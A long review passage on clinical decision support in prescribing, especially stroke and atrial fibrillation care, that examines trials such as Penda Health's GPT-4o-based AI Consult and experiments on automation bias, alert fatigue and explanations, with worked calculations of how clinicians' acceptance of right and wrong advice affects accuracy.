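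The Swedish trial CDS-AF, reported in *A clinical decision support tool for improving adherence to guidelines* (Karlsson, Nilsson and colleagues, 2018), randomised all 43 primary care clinics in the county of Östergötland. In 22 of them, a pop-up appeared when someone opened the record of a patient who had atrial fibrillation and a raised risk of stroke but no anticoagulant. Clicking on it showed the patient's estimated yearly stroke risk. The doctor could then prescribe a drug, postpone the decision, or decline and choose a reason.

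After a year, the share of eligible patients on an anticoagulant had risen from 70.3% to 73.0% in the clinics with the pop-up and from 70.0% to 71.2% in the others. The adjusted difference was 1.6 percentage points (0.3 to 2.8), well below the five points the researchers had considered meaningful when they planned the trial. Strokes, TIAs and other clots were about equally common, at 49 per 1,000 patients with AF in the clinics with the pop-up and 47 in the others.

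A difference in strokes would have been surprising. A gain of 1.6 percentage points means about 126 more patients on treatment. If 5% of them would otherwise have had a stroke within the year, that is about six strokes, and anticoagulants might have prevented four of them. That is a small number compared with the roughly 400 events in the clinics with the pop-up.

These clinics also had fewer significant bleeds (12 vs. 16 per 1,000, p = 0.04). Chance is the more likely explanation, because anticoagulants cause bleeding and a tool that increases their use is unlikely to reduce it. Karlsson and colleagues also tested the difference without accounting for the grouping of patients by clinic, which makes a chance finding more likely.

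Doctors recorded a reason for leaving 663 patients untreated, and for 285 of them the reason was "other". The contraindications they gave were mostly a risk of bleeding and falls, or a terminal illness, which can be good reasons not to treat. More than 2,100 eligible patients were still without an anticoagulant at the end, so at least two-thirds of them had no recorded reason.

Ru, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of an artificial intelligence-assisted tool on non-valvular atrial fibrillation anticoagulation management*, describe a planned trial in Shanghai with 498 patients at 14 community health centres. China had more room for improvement than Sweden, since nearly two-thirds of high-risk patients with atrial fibrillation (AF) in a Chinese registry they cite were on antiplatelet drugs. The software estimates the risks of stroke and bleeding and suggests treatment or referral, and the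 GP makes the final decision. GPs in both groups receive training in AF, so the comparison should isolate the software's effect better than GOLDEN BRIDGE II did. In an earlier pilot, a health centre that used the software for 53 patients improved its anticoagulant treatment compared with a centre without it.

The Shanghai trial's main outcome is the share of treatment decisions for newly diagnosed patients that agree with the software's recommendations. Agreement means good treatment if the software applies the guidelines correctly and the guidelines suit the patient. Otherwise, a GP who rejects a bad suggestion lowers the score.

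### Warnings from a language model in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi, has used an LLM-based system called AI Consult since 2024. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. The system uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but the clinicians may well keep the same habits with newer ones.

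In the version that Penda introduced in 2025, the model reviews the record each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the drugs. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe three possible results in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and a red warning pops up and stays until the clinician acknowledges it. After acknowledging a red warning, the clinician can change the plan or leave it as it is.

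*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in which researchers randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the system's signals between April and July 2025. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and found most of them sound. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

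They judged 716 responses unjustified, although clinicians had completely ignored only 232 warnings. Clinicians had therefore followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of the unjustified cases. A hospital that counted every partly followed warning as accepted would report a seemingly reassuring acceptance rate of 77%.

Patients did about equally well in both groups. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the system and 2.0% of the others. Failure included returning with the same symptoms or unexpectedly needing emergency care. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the system (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08), but neither the crude nor the adjusted result shows a clear difference. The direction may have reversed because patients were spread unevenly across clinics, some of which may have had more failures than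 others. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the system and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the group with the system. But they judged from the clinicians' notes, and clinicians could copy parts of the model's advice into those notes, so some of the improvement may be in the documentation rather than the care.

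Uptake also depends on how actively an organisation encourages it. Before this trial, Penda compared clinicians with and without the same system over 39,849 visits and tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning. For clinicians without the system, the software ran in the background without showing its warnings, so Penda could calculate the same rate. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the warnings. It fell substantially after Penda arranged peer coaching and sent clinicians their own rates and how they ranked among their colleagues.

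Doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes in this study found that clinicians with the system made 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. At follow-up, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients of the other clinicians, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. In the later trial, the clinicians received no extra incentives to use the system, which may be one reason much of its sound advice had little effect.

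Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. They studied 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians still had to press a button to get advice. In 62% of these visits, clinicians changed nothing in response. Reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and the final notes at least partly reflected it in 67 of these (58%). When the clinician's first notes contained a safety problem, the advice led to a full or partial correction in only 22% of cases.

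That comparison is less reliable than it looks. The team re-examined the most serious cases and found that most involved an omission by the LLM, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the notes. A clinician who then carried on as planned could count as having adopted harmful advice, even though the advice didn't change the plan. This is closer to an omission error than to a commission error. Clinicians who left most of their plans unchanged would therefore appear to adopt this kind of bad advice often and good advice rarely, even if they had no preference for bad advice.

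### Alert fatigue and the override rate

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore all warnings after seeing too many useless ones. Hospital prescribers commonly override most of the medication warnings that ordering systems show them, and many of those warnings are of little use. For example, a warning that clopidogrel duplicates aspirin only delays a neurologist who wants both drugs for 21 days. A warning that the apixaban dose is too high for an 82-year-old woman who weighs 55 kg deserves the neurologist's attention, but it may look the same on the screen.

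Even fairly accurate software gives many false warnings when errors are rare. Suppose that it checks 1,000 drug orders, 20 of which contain a serious error. It catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the 980 sound orders:

False warnings: 980 × 0.10 = 98

Share of warnings that are right: 18 ÷ (18 + 98) ≈ 16%

A prescriber who judged all 116 warnings correctly would override the 98 that flagged acceptable orders, or 84%. A prescriber who overrode the same share at random, without reading the warnings, would correct only about three of the 18 errors. A prescriber who accepted every warning would have an override rate of zero and correct all 18 errors, but would also change 98 orders that were fine. A manager who saw only the override rates couldn't tell the first prescriber from the second and might well prefer the third.

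Developers can make the software less sensitive. If it flagged only 2% of the sound orders and caught 14 errors, about two in five warnings would be correct, and prescribers would have more reason to read them. But it would also miss four more of the serious errors.

In Penda's early tests, the model gave red warnings when parts of a patient's history were missing. The warnings were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have meant writing much fuller notes than the clinics were used to, so the team relaxed the threshold. A separate fault occurred when a clinician acknowledged a red warning. The model then checked the next section while the clinician was still typing it, which could set off another red warning about unfinished notes.

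Penda ranks clinicians higher for resolving red warnings, whether or not the warnings are right. The main outcome in Shanghai has the same weakness. Penda reviewed the warnings and found them generally good, which makes its ranking easier to defend. A hospital that used the same ranking without reviewing the warnings would be training its prescribers to agree with the software.

### Why clinicians accept or ignore advice

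In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) analysed logs of the button version of AI Consult and interviewed Penda's staff about it. Clinicians used it in 4% of visits at first and in 47% eight months later. Some had feared it would replace them or doubted it had anything to add, but came to trust it through training and support from colleagues.

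Much of the remaining variation came from clinicians' confidence in their own judgement, as they often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. Six of those interviewed kept it for complex or unclear cases, and ten used it only occasionally, often to confirm what they had already decided. Using the tool selectively saves time, but it works only if clinicians can tell which cases are difficult. A minor stroke in a patient with undiagnosed AF can look simple, so a confident prescriber might not ask for advice. Obong’o and colleagues recommend alternatives to tools that give advice only on request, and Penda's later version checks every visit automatically.

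Clinicians lost some trust in the tool because its advice didn't always fit local practice. It sometimes recommended drugs that weren't available in Kenya or tests that the clinics didn't usually do, and one clinician complained that it mistook a cough syrup for an antibiotic. Agweyu and colleagues argue that such mistakes led clinicians to ignore good advice as well. A stroke system that recommended the American dose of alteplase in Japan would probably, and rightly, lose its users' trust in the same way.

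Clinicians also preferred short answers, choosing the summary, at most a paragraph long, in 61% of requests and the comprehensive version in 15%. A paragraph is easier to read between patients, but it leaves less room for the reasons a prescriber would need to check.

Good advice can also come too late. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to change them. Some wrote their notes only after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. The system also slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and Penda's engineers had to bring the average wait below three seconds. Delay would be worse in emergency stroke care, where a warning that the patient took apixaban that morning is useless once the patient has been injected with tenecteplase.

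Clinicians' ratings of a tool are a poor guide to whether they act on its advice. Obong'o and colleagues analysed logs in which clinicians had rated about a third of the model's answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. Yet Agweyu and colleagues, who reviewed visits from the last three months of the same period, found that most advice changed nothing. Clinicians may like advice that confirms their plan, or they may be polite about their employer's software. The ratings also come from staff at one private company. Stroke specialists may have other reasons for ignoring advice, because they know their narrower field much better than a clinical officer can know all of medicine.

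### What the logs leave out

A log of followed suggestions doesn't show whether the prescriber checked them. Suppose software suggests 21 days of aspirin and clopidogrel to two neurologists with similar patients. The first reads the ECG and the scan, considers whether the patient could have atrial fibrillation, and agrees. The second signs without looking at the ECG or the scan. Both logs show a suggestion at 10:02 and a signed order at 10:03, and both patients get the right drugs. The difference would show only if the suggestion were wrong, because the first neurologist might then override it.

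More detailed logs would only help a little in determining whether a neurologist thought about a suggestion before accepting it. A neurologist may sign quickly because they studied the case before the suggestion appeared, or slowly because they took a phone call. A log can show that they opened the ECG but not that they looked for atrial fibrillation. Asking for reasons doesn't solve the problem either. The Dutch and Swedish systems asked for a reason only when the doctor declined a suggestion, so acceptances came with no explanation.

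A log also can't show whether the suggestion influenced the clinician. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician may have decided on a change before asking the LLM but not yet typed it. If the LLM then recommended the same change, the log would look as though the clinician had followed its advice. Penda's comparison with clinicians who never saw the warnings helps here by showing how often final notes meet the model's criteria anyway.

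Even with such a comparison, the meaning of a change can be unclear. During the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits that first triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the system. The researchers suggest that these clinicians had learned to avoid mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that didn't trigger warnings, which isn't always the same as avoiding mistakes.

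## Experiments with correct and incorrect suggestions

When the software's suggestion is correct, the log looks the same whether the neurologist read the ECG or accepted the suggestion without reading it. Researchers therefore show prescribers deliberately incorrect suggestions and count how many they accept. Doing this with real patients would be unethical, so most of these experiments use short written cases called vignettes.

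In the basic design, prescribers decide on some cases with no advice, some with correct advice and some with deliberately incorrect advice. A panel of experts agrees on the correct answers beforehand, and researchers randomly assign the type of advice to each case so that the hard cases don't all get incorrect suggestions. The cases without advice are needed because a doctor who makes a mistake after incorrect advice may not have known the answer anyway. If prescribers do worse with incorrect advice than with none, the advice has led them away from decisions they would have got right.

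Some researchers ask for a decision, show the advice and then ask again. This shows which decisions changed and in which direction. But a second look can improve a decision even without advice, and people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. On a ward, by contrast, the suggestion may appear before the prescriber has decided anything.

### A worked example

Suppose that doctors, on their own, choose the right drug in 80% of 1,000 cases. The software is right 90% of the time, whether or not the doctors chose correctly. The doctors then follow its advice in 60% of the cases where only the software was right, and in 30% of those where only they had been right.

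Decisions that improve: 200 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 108

Decisions that worsen: 800 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 24

Right in the end: 800 + 108 − 24 = 884, or 88.4%

The advice helps the doctors, but they still do slightly worse than the software alone. Of their 116 remaining errors, 72 come from rejecting correct advice and 24 from following incorrect advice. In the other 20 cases, the doctor and the software were both wrong from the start.

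By the same figures, the doctor's final decision stops a little over half of the software's errors. The software makes 100 errors, and the doctors initially have the right answer in 80 of those cases and keep it in 56.

The result depends heavily on how often doctors follow each kind of advice:

| Right advice taken up | Wrong advice followed | Decisions improved | Decisions worsened | Right in the end |
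|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 30% | 10% | 54 | 8 | 84.6% |
| 60% | 60% | 108 | 48 | 86.0% |
| 60% | 30% | 108 | 24 | 88.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 180 | 80 | 90.0% |
| 90% | 60% | 162 | 48 | 91.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 180 | 0 | 98.0% |

The sceptical doctors in the second row spoil only eight decisions, but they reject so much good advice that they would do better to accept every suggestion. The doctors in the sixth row spoil twice as many decisions as those in the fourth but still have a better average score. An average score doesn't show how dangerous the spoiled decisions are.

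In the third row, the doctors follow right and wrong advice equally often, so they can't tell one from the other. They gain six percentage points all the same. If doctors are right in a share d of cases, the software in a share s, and doctors follow any advice that differs from their own choice in a share f, the change in accuracy is

(1 − d) × s × f − d × (1 − s) × f = f × (s − d)

Doctors who cannot judge the advice therefore do better with the software when it is more accurate than they are, and worse when it is less accurate. If the software were right in only 70% of cases, the accuracy of the doctors in the third row would drop from 80% to 74%. Doctors who follow right advice 60% of the time and wrong advice 30% of the time would still improve, but only to 81.2%.

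The assumption that the software and the doctors make errors independently also matters. Suppose that all 100 software errors fell among the 200 cases that doctors get wrong, perhaps because those patients are unusual. Incorrect advice would then never replace a doctor's correct answer, and 86% of decisions would be right, but the doctors would stop none of the software's errors.

### Early experiments on prescribing

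In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed studies from several fields. They noted that most studies found better overall performance with decision support, but that researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it could cause.

Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, tested how software advice changed British GPs' prescriptions. Twenty-six GPs each prescribed for 20 invented patients, then saw the advice and could change their prescription. The advice was wrong in 30% of cases. The GPs were right in 50.4% of the 520 cases before seeing the advice and in 58.3% afterwards. After seeing it, they changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%.

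The 5.2% rate understates how often wrong advice misled the GPs, because they could make this error only when they had started with the right answer and then received wrong advice. That happened in roughly 79 cases, and they gave up the right answer in 27 of them, about a third. When they started with a wrong answer and received right advice, they switched to the right answer about 38% of the time. Goddard likewise found that GPs switched about as often after wrong advice as after right advice. They improved mainly because the software was right more often than they were.

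Four GPs called the software unreliable at the end, yet each had changed between two and four prescriptions, and two of them had changed at least one from right to wrong. GPs with less clinical experience changed prescriptions more often. After changing a prescription, GPs were on average more confident in their decision, which would make them less likely to look for a mistake.

In one scenario, the answer key conflicts with current guidelines. The patient is a 45-year-old man with short episodes of AF and a disease that thickens the heart muscle. The key accepted aspirin and counted warfarin as wrong. Current guidelines recommend an anticoagulant, such as warfarin, for patients with AF and this disease, whatever their stroke score. A GP who followed the "wrong" suggestion in 2012 therefore chose a treatment closer to what guidelines now recommend.

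*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) studied warnings instead of suggested drugs. In the experiment, 120 Australian medical students in their last two years entered prescriptions into a simulated ordering system. Each of nine scenarios listed three or eight drugs, one of which was dangerous for the patient. The system gave no warnings in three scenarios, warned about the dangerous drug in another three, and warned about a safe one instead in the last three.

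Without warnings, students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios. They missed it in 8.3% when the system warned them correctly and in 77.8% when it failed to warn them. They withheld the safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios with a false warning, compared with 7.4% without any warning. The researchers had told the students that the warnings were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference built into the system.

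The rise from 49.1% to 77.8% clearly shows omission errors, but the missing warnings may not be the only cause. Every scenario with a missing warning also contained a false one, and students who thought they had just found an error in the list may have stopped looking for another. In a second analysis, students who made omission errors had a lower mental workload than those who didn't, so overload is an unlikely explanation.

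These students would still have missed fewer dangerous drugs with fairly unreliable software than with none. If the warnings failed in one scenario in ten and the students behaved in the same way, they would miss about 15% of the dangerous drugs (0.9 × 8.3% + 0.1 × 77.8%), less than a third of what they missed unaided. The warnings would have to fail in nearly six scenarios in ten before the students missed more than they did unaided. The calculation leaves out the safe drugs that students withheld, and most of the students had no training in electronic prescribing.

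Experienced prescribers reacted very differently in an experiment on antidepressants. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) recruited 220 American clinicians, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists, for *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. Five specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each of five invented patients as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. Clinicians received the score of the drug they picked. One in three of the recommendations they saw was wrong.

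Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice, 0.384 with correct recommendations and 0.299 with wrong ones. Only the drop with wrong recommendations was statistically significant. Across all cases with advice they scored 0.356, about the same as without it, although accepting every recommendation would have scored 0.667. They scored lowest, at 0.262, when a wrong recommendation came with a list of the patient's features that supposedly supported it.

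Correct advice had a small benefit partly because choosing an antidepressant often involves trial and error. The screen also listed five options, so a clinician could pass over the top one and still make a reasonable choice. Jacobs and colleagues presented each recommendation as the work of a different model, so clinicians could not learn whether to trust any one of them. On a ward, doctors use the same software every day and form an opinion of it, whether accurate or not.

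Greater familiarity with machine learning was associated with slightly lower scores and higher confidence. Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug in 5% of cases, compared with 34% among those who were not at all familiar with it. The extremely familiar group avoided some bad advice because they ignored nearly all the advice they received.

### Right advice that doctors didn't use

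Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, studied decisions about drugs that many stroke patients take for years, although the patients in their nine invented cases had not yet had a stroke or heart attack. For each case, 102 Indonesian doctors estimated the patient's ten-year risk of such an event and decided whether to prescribe aspirin, a statin or blood pressure drugs. They had no software for three cases, an established risk calculator for another three, and what the researchers called AI-based support for the remaining three.

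In the third condition, a GP and three heart specialists, rather than an AI, wrote the advice. They imitated a model that takes account of facts the calculator leaves out, such as obesity and a family history of early heart attacks. The same group had set the right answers, so the experiment shows what doctors do with advice that is almost always right. The table gives the share of 306 decisions that were right in each condition.

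| | No software | Risk calculator | "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of risk | 44.1% | 45.8% | 70.9% |
| Aspirin | 67.3% | 71.9% | 62.7% |
| Statin | 35.3% | 60.5% | 64.4% |
| Blood pressure drugs | 80.1% | 81.4% | 84.3% |

Statin prescribing improved most, from a very low starting point. The doctors had four options, no statin or one of three strengths, so random guesses would have been right 25% of the time. The calculator helped almost as much as the specialists' advice, even though it hardly improved the doctors' estimates of risk. The doctors may have needed a reminder of which strength to prescribe more than a better estimate of risk.

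The differences for aspirin and blood pressure drugs could be due to chance. Even with correct advice on the screen, doctors made the right decision about whether to prescribe aspirin only 62.7% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Susanto and colleagues suggest that doctors ignored the advice on aspirin or didn't look at the guideline. Unnecessary aspirin exposes a healthy person to a risk of bleeding, so under-reliance on correct advice can also do harm.

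Doctors misjudged the risk in 29% of the cases with "AI" advice. Assuming the advice never turned a correct judgement into a wrong one, they followed it in just under half of the cases they would otherwise have misjudged. Afterwards, 79% agreed that they would follow the tool's recommendations. Some doctors complained that it gave a risk level without reasons. Such under-reliance may be sensible for a doctor who cannot know that the advice came from specialists.

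### Language models and cited sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, an LLM that retrieves and cites medical texts, judged whether each citation supported that answer, and gave a final answer. The wrong answers were mistakes CORA had actually made, so they were as plausible as LLM errors are in practice.

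The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 736 answers and changed 23 from right to wrong. When they were initially wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 64.3% of cases. When they were initially right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases and abandoned it in 35.4%. Both rates are slightly higher than those in the worked example. Unlike Goddard's GPs, these physicians clearly had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

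The averages don't show how much the results differed between correct and incorrect suggestions. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 cases, and in those the physicians' accuracy rose from 73% to 90%. In the 92 cases where it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 52% to 34%, so their final decisions avoided only about a third of the LLM's errors.

CORA was also wrong more often in cases that the physicians had got wrong on their own (20%) than in those they had answered correctly (9%). In these experiments, then, a doctor was somewhat less likely to know the answer when the software needed correcting.

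Physicians' decisions were strongly associated with whether they thought the citations supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and the physician had initially been wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they judged that at least one citation supported it, compared with 34% if they saw no support. When CORA was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians abandoned their own answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported CORA, compared with 2 of 25 if they saw no support.

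These groups are small and weren't randomized, since they depend on whether each physician saw the citation as supportive. A physician who already doubted her answer may have read the source more generously. Still, the finding is worrying for stroke software that retrieves guidelines, because checking a citation won't reveal that the LLM left the patient's AF out of its summary.

The experiment may even make ordinary use look better than it is, since the researchers required physicians to judge the citations, which many in a busy clinic would presumably not open. On the other hand, answering dermatology questions with fixed options is very different from ordering a drug, and wrong answers had no consequences for anyone.

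*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when they used an advanced LLM that was sometimes wrong. Like CORA's questions, the trial concerned physicians' reasoning about cases, not the treatment of patients.

### When clinicians kept their own decision

Clinicians don't always follow wrong advice. In a 2024 experiment, 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals decided whether to switch each of 12 patients from intravenous antibiotics to tablets. They always had the patient's data and the official British decision aid, and sometimes they also saw recommendations from an AI model and from guideline-based software.

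The advice made no clear difference in most cases. When the researchers chose cases in which the AI was wrong, clinicians often stuck to their own decision. The clearest change came in a case where both the AI and the guideline software advised against switching. Most clinicians who didn't see the advice chose to switch, while most of those who saw it did not.

Several features of this experiment probably made wrong advice easier to resist. The clinicians were making a familiar yes-or-no decision and had the official criteria in front of them. They also had a second recommendation, which could alert them to a problem if it contradicted the AI. A clinician who sees only a suggestion of aspirin and clopidogrel doesn't get that warning. The AI's explanations can't have helped much, because clinicians opened them only 9% of the time.

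Across all 504 decisions, the AI's advice had a small effect. Clinicians were less likely to switch to tablets when they had it, yet half of them disagreed that it had changed their decisions. Clinicians who sincerely report that they always make up their own minds may be wrong. Advice to continue the present treatment can feel cautious, so doctors may accept it more readily than advice to start something new. In stroke care, clinicians might accept a wrong suggestion to delay an anticoagulant for the same reason.

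### Software that reads stroke scans

Before thrombectomy, clinicians use CT angiography, a scan with injected dye, to see whether a clot blocks one of the brain's large arteries. *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* (Nagaratnam, Mathieson and colleagues, 2025) tested how software that marks such blockages affects clinicians' decisions. Twenty-one British clinicians, mostly stroke consultants, read up to 20 old scans with short patient histories. Half of the patients had a blockage. Readers who completed both sessions saw every scan once with the software's markings and once without, at least two weeks apart.

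With the software, readers found 94% of the blockages, compared with 82% without it, and correctly cleared 91% of the other scans, compared with 75%. They also recommended treatment more often, at rates of 38% with the software and 36% without it for thrombolysis, and 26% and 20% for thrombectomy. A further 21% with the software and 17% without it would have given thrombolysis after more imaging, and 33% in both conditions would have done the same for thrombectomy.

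These increases could easily be due to chance. With about 330 readings in each condition, a difference of two percentage points is well within random variation, and even a six-point difference isn't firm evidence of an effect.

More treatment is not necessarily better, and Nagaratnam and colleagues didn't score the treatment choices as right or wrong. If few readers ticked both thrombectomy options, they recommended thrombectomy, immediately or after more imaging, in about 59% of readings with the software, although only half of the scans showed the kind of blockage being studied. None of the patients had bleeding, so the experiment also couldn't reveal the most dangerous mistake, giving thrombolysis to a patient with a brain haemorrhage.

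The software also halved how often readers said they needed a second opinion, from 12% of readings to 6%. The researchers counted this answer as an error, which exaggerates the improvement. When they left those readings out, the software still helped readers find blockages, but its effect on whether they correctly identified scans without blockages was no longer statistically significant. A junior doctor who is unsure about a scan at night is usually right to ask a colleague, who may catch an error.

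Overall accuracy improved by about ten points, but the change for individual readers ranged from a loss of ten points to a gain of 44. The paper doesn't separate the scans that the software read correctly from any it misread, so nobody can tell whether the readers who got worse had followed its mistakes. Several of the researchers worked for Brainomix, which makes the software.

None of the experiments described here measured how stroke specialists respond to a deliberately wrong drug suggestion. A direct test would include patients for whom the wrong drug is dangerous, such as a patient with atrial fibrillation whose record doesn't mention it or one who took apixaban that morning. It would also have to score the drug each specialist ordered, because a specialist can notice a clot on a scan and still approve the wrong treatment for it.

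### From vignettes to real wards

Vignettes may make doctors look either more or less careful than they are. Susanto and colleagues point out that participants may try harder because they know researchers are watching, or take less care because their mistakes harm no one. A vignette also puts all the relevant facts on one page. On a ward, checking a suggestion can mean finding a heart recording from another department, and some prescribers who would have checked the vignette won't do that. But a real prescriber can talk to the patient, and may learn about the apixaban that way.

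Time pressure is a particular concern in stroke, but there is little evidence on it. Goddard planned to test it but recruited too few GPs. Lyell and colleagues interrupted their students with a dose calculation and found no effect, but the half-finished order stayed on the screen, so it was easy to resume. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, put 28 pathology experts under time limits while they estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts gave up a correct estimate because of the software's suggestion about 7% of the time. Under time pressure this was no more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts gave the software's figure more weight. A drug order is usually a choice between options rather than a numerical estimate, so it's hard to say what larger errors of this kind would mean for thrombolysis.

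Most of these experiments also contain far more errors than a hospital would accept from its software. The advice was wrong in 30% of Goddard's cases, in a third of the cases with advice in Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, and in 12 of 40 cases in a mammography experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*. Researchers need many wrong suggestions to measure how people respond to them, but a participant who sees one every few minutes may become suspicious. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on highly accurate automation and so became worse at noticing its rare failures.

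Suppose, as a variation on the worked example, that the software is right in 98% of cases, and that doctors come to follow right advice 90% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. Their accuracy rises to about 96%, and wrong advice spoils 13 decisions in 1,000 instead of 24. Patients are better off than before, but doctors stop only about three of the software's 20 errors, so their final decision hardly serves as a check any more.

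Experience only partly protects clinicians from incorrect suggestions. In the mammography experiment, the first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the software's credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of scans that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A stroke unit that relies on a consultant to catch errors during the day may have much less protection at night, when a junior doctor is more likely to sign the order.

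The problem also occurs in ordinary care. ECG machines have long printed their own interpretation of the tracing, and some wrongly report AF. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary anticoagulants and heart rhythm drugs. These were real patients, and clinicians could have checked the tracing themselves. Stroke software that treated such an interpretation as fact would suggest apixaban, and a prescriber who had already accepted the interpretation would have no reason to object.

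## Tests of safeguards for independent judgement

A prescriber who reads the heart tracing herself can catch a false report of AF, and designers have tried several ways to get her to look. Some change what the screen displays or when, while others involve a second person. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards, mostly in intensive care or on diagnostic puzzles, but none of the experiments below tested a drug decision in stroke.

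### Explanations

An explanation should give the prescriber something to check. If software suggests aspirin and clopidogrel because the patient has no atrial fibrillation, a neurologist who saw an irregular rhythm last night can identify the error. But an explanation can also make a wrong suggestion more convincing, so a useful test has to compare how explanations affect clinicians' agreement with right and wrong advice.

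An early experiment on prescribing couldn't make that comparison. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Depending on the patient, the doctors saw no advice, the doses colleagues had chosen, the doses an AI suggested, or the AI's doses with a list of the patient data that had influenced them most.

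The AI's advice shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml an hour with one, so the explanation made no real difference. Nobody knows the best dose for such patients, so the shifts could have been improvements or mistakes. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful didn't follow the explained advice any more closely than other doctors did.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment by the same group, in which some of the AI's recommended doses were deliberately unsafe. In a mock ward, 38 doctors treated a mannequin. They chose their own doses, saw the AI's doses with four kinds of explanation, and said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give the drugs automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if cases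 in which they asked for a senior opinion are included.

The explanations don't seem to be what helped the doctors recognise unsafe advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report where 19 of these doctors looked. Their gaze rested on the AI's screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times on average, compared with 704), but nearly all the extra attention went to the recommended dose. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a modest increase in attention to the explanations. The doctors didn't look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often either. The unsafe doses were extreme, and a doctor who had just chosen her own dose could presumably recognise them without looking anything up. A stroke doctor wouldn't have that clue if the AI suggested clopidogrel for a patient with unrecorded AF, because both the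 drug and the dose would be ordinary.

The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who stopped them at the same rates would block about eight unsafe ones and 287 safe ones. Few hospital teams would tolerate that many unnecessary stops for long. The participants had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet evaluated the system prospectively, which probably made them warier than a doctor who has used the same software for a year.

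Other research on the effect of explanations is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes one study in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. It also links over-reliance to very reassuring explanations and to time pressure. According to *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, richer explanations can increase reliance on the software even when they are incorrect. Bokov and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians agreed more often with a diagnosis when an LLM explained it, even though the explanations contained significant errors. The American psychiatrists in the antidepressant experiment scored lowest when a wrong recommendation came with supporting features.

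The type of explanation may account for some of the disagreement. An explanation such as "No AF on 72 hours of monitoring, report of 3 May" refers the prescriber to a document they can open. A list of influential features, or a fluent paragraph about small-vessel disease, mostly repeats the information that led the software to the wrong answer.

Explanations also help only if prescribers read them, and in the British antibiotic experiment prescribers opened only 9% of them. Showing one short reason next to the suggestion avoids the extra click, but it takes up space and attention on every order, including the many that are right.

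### Withholding uncertain advice

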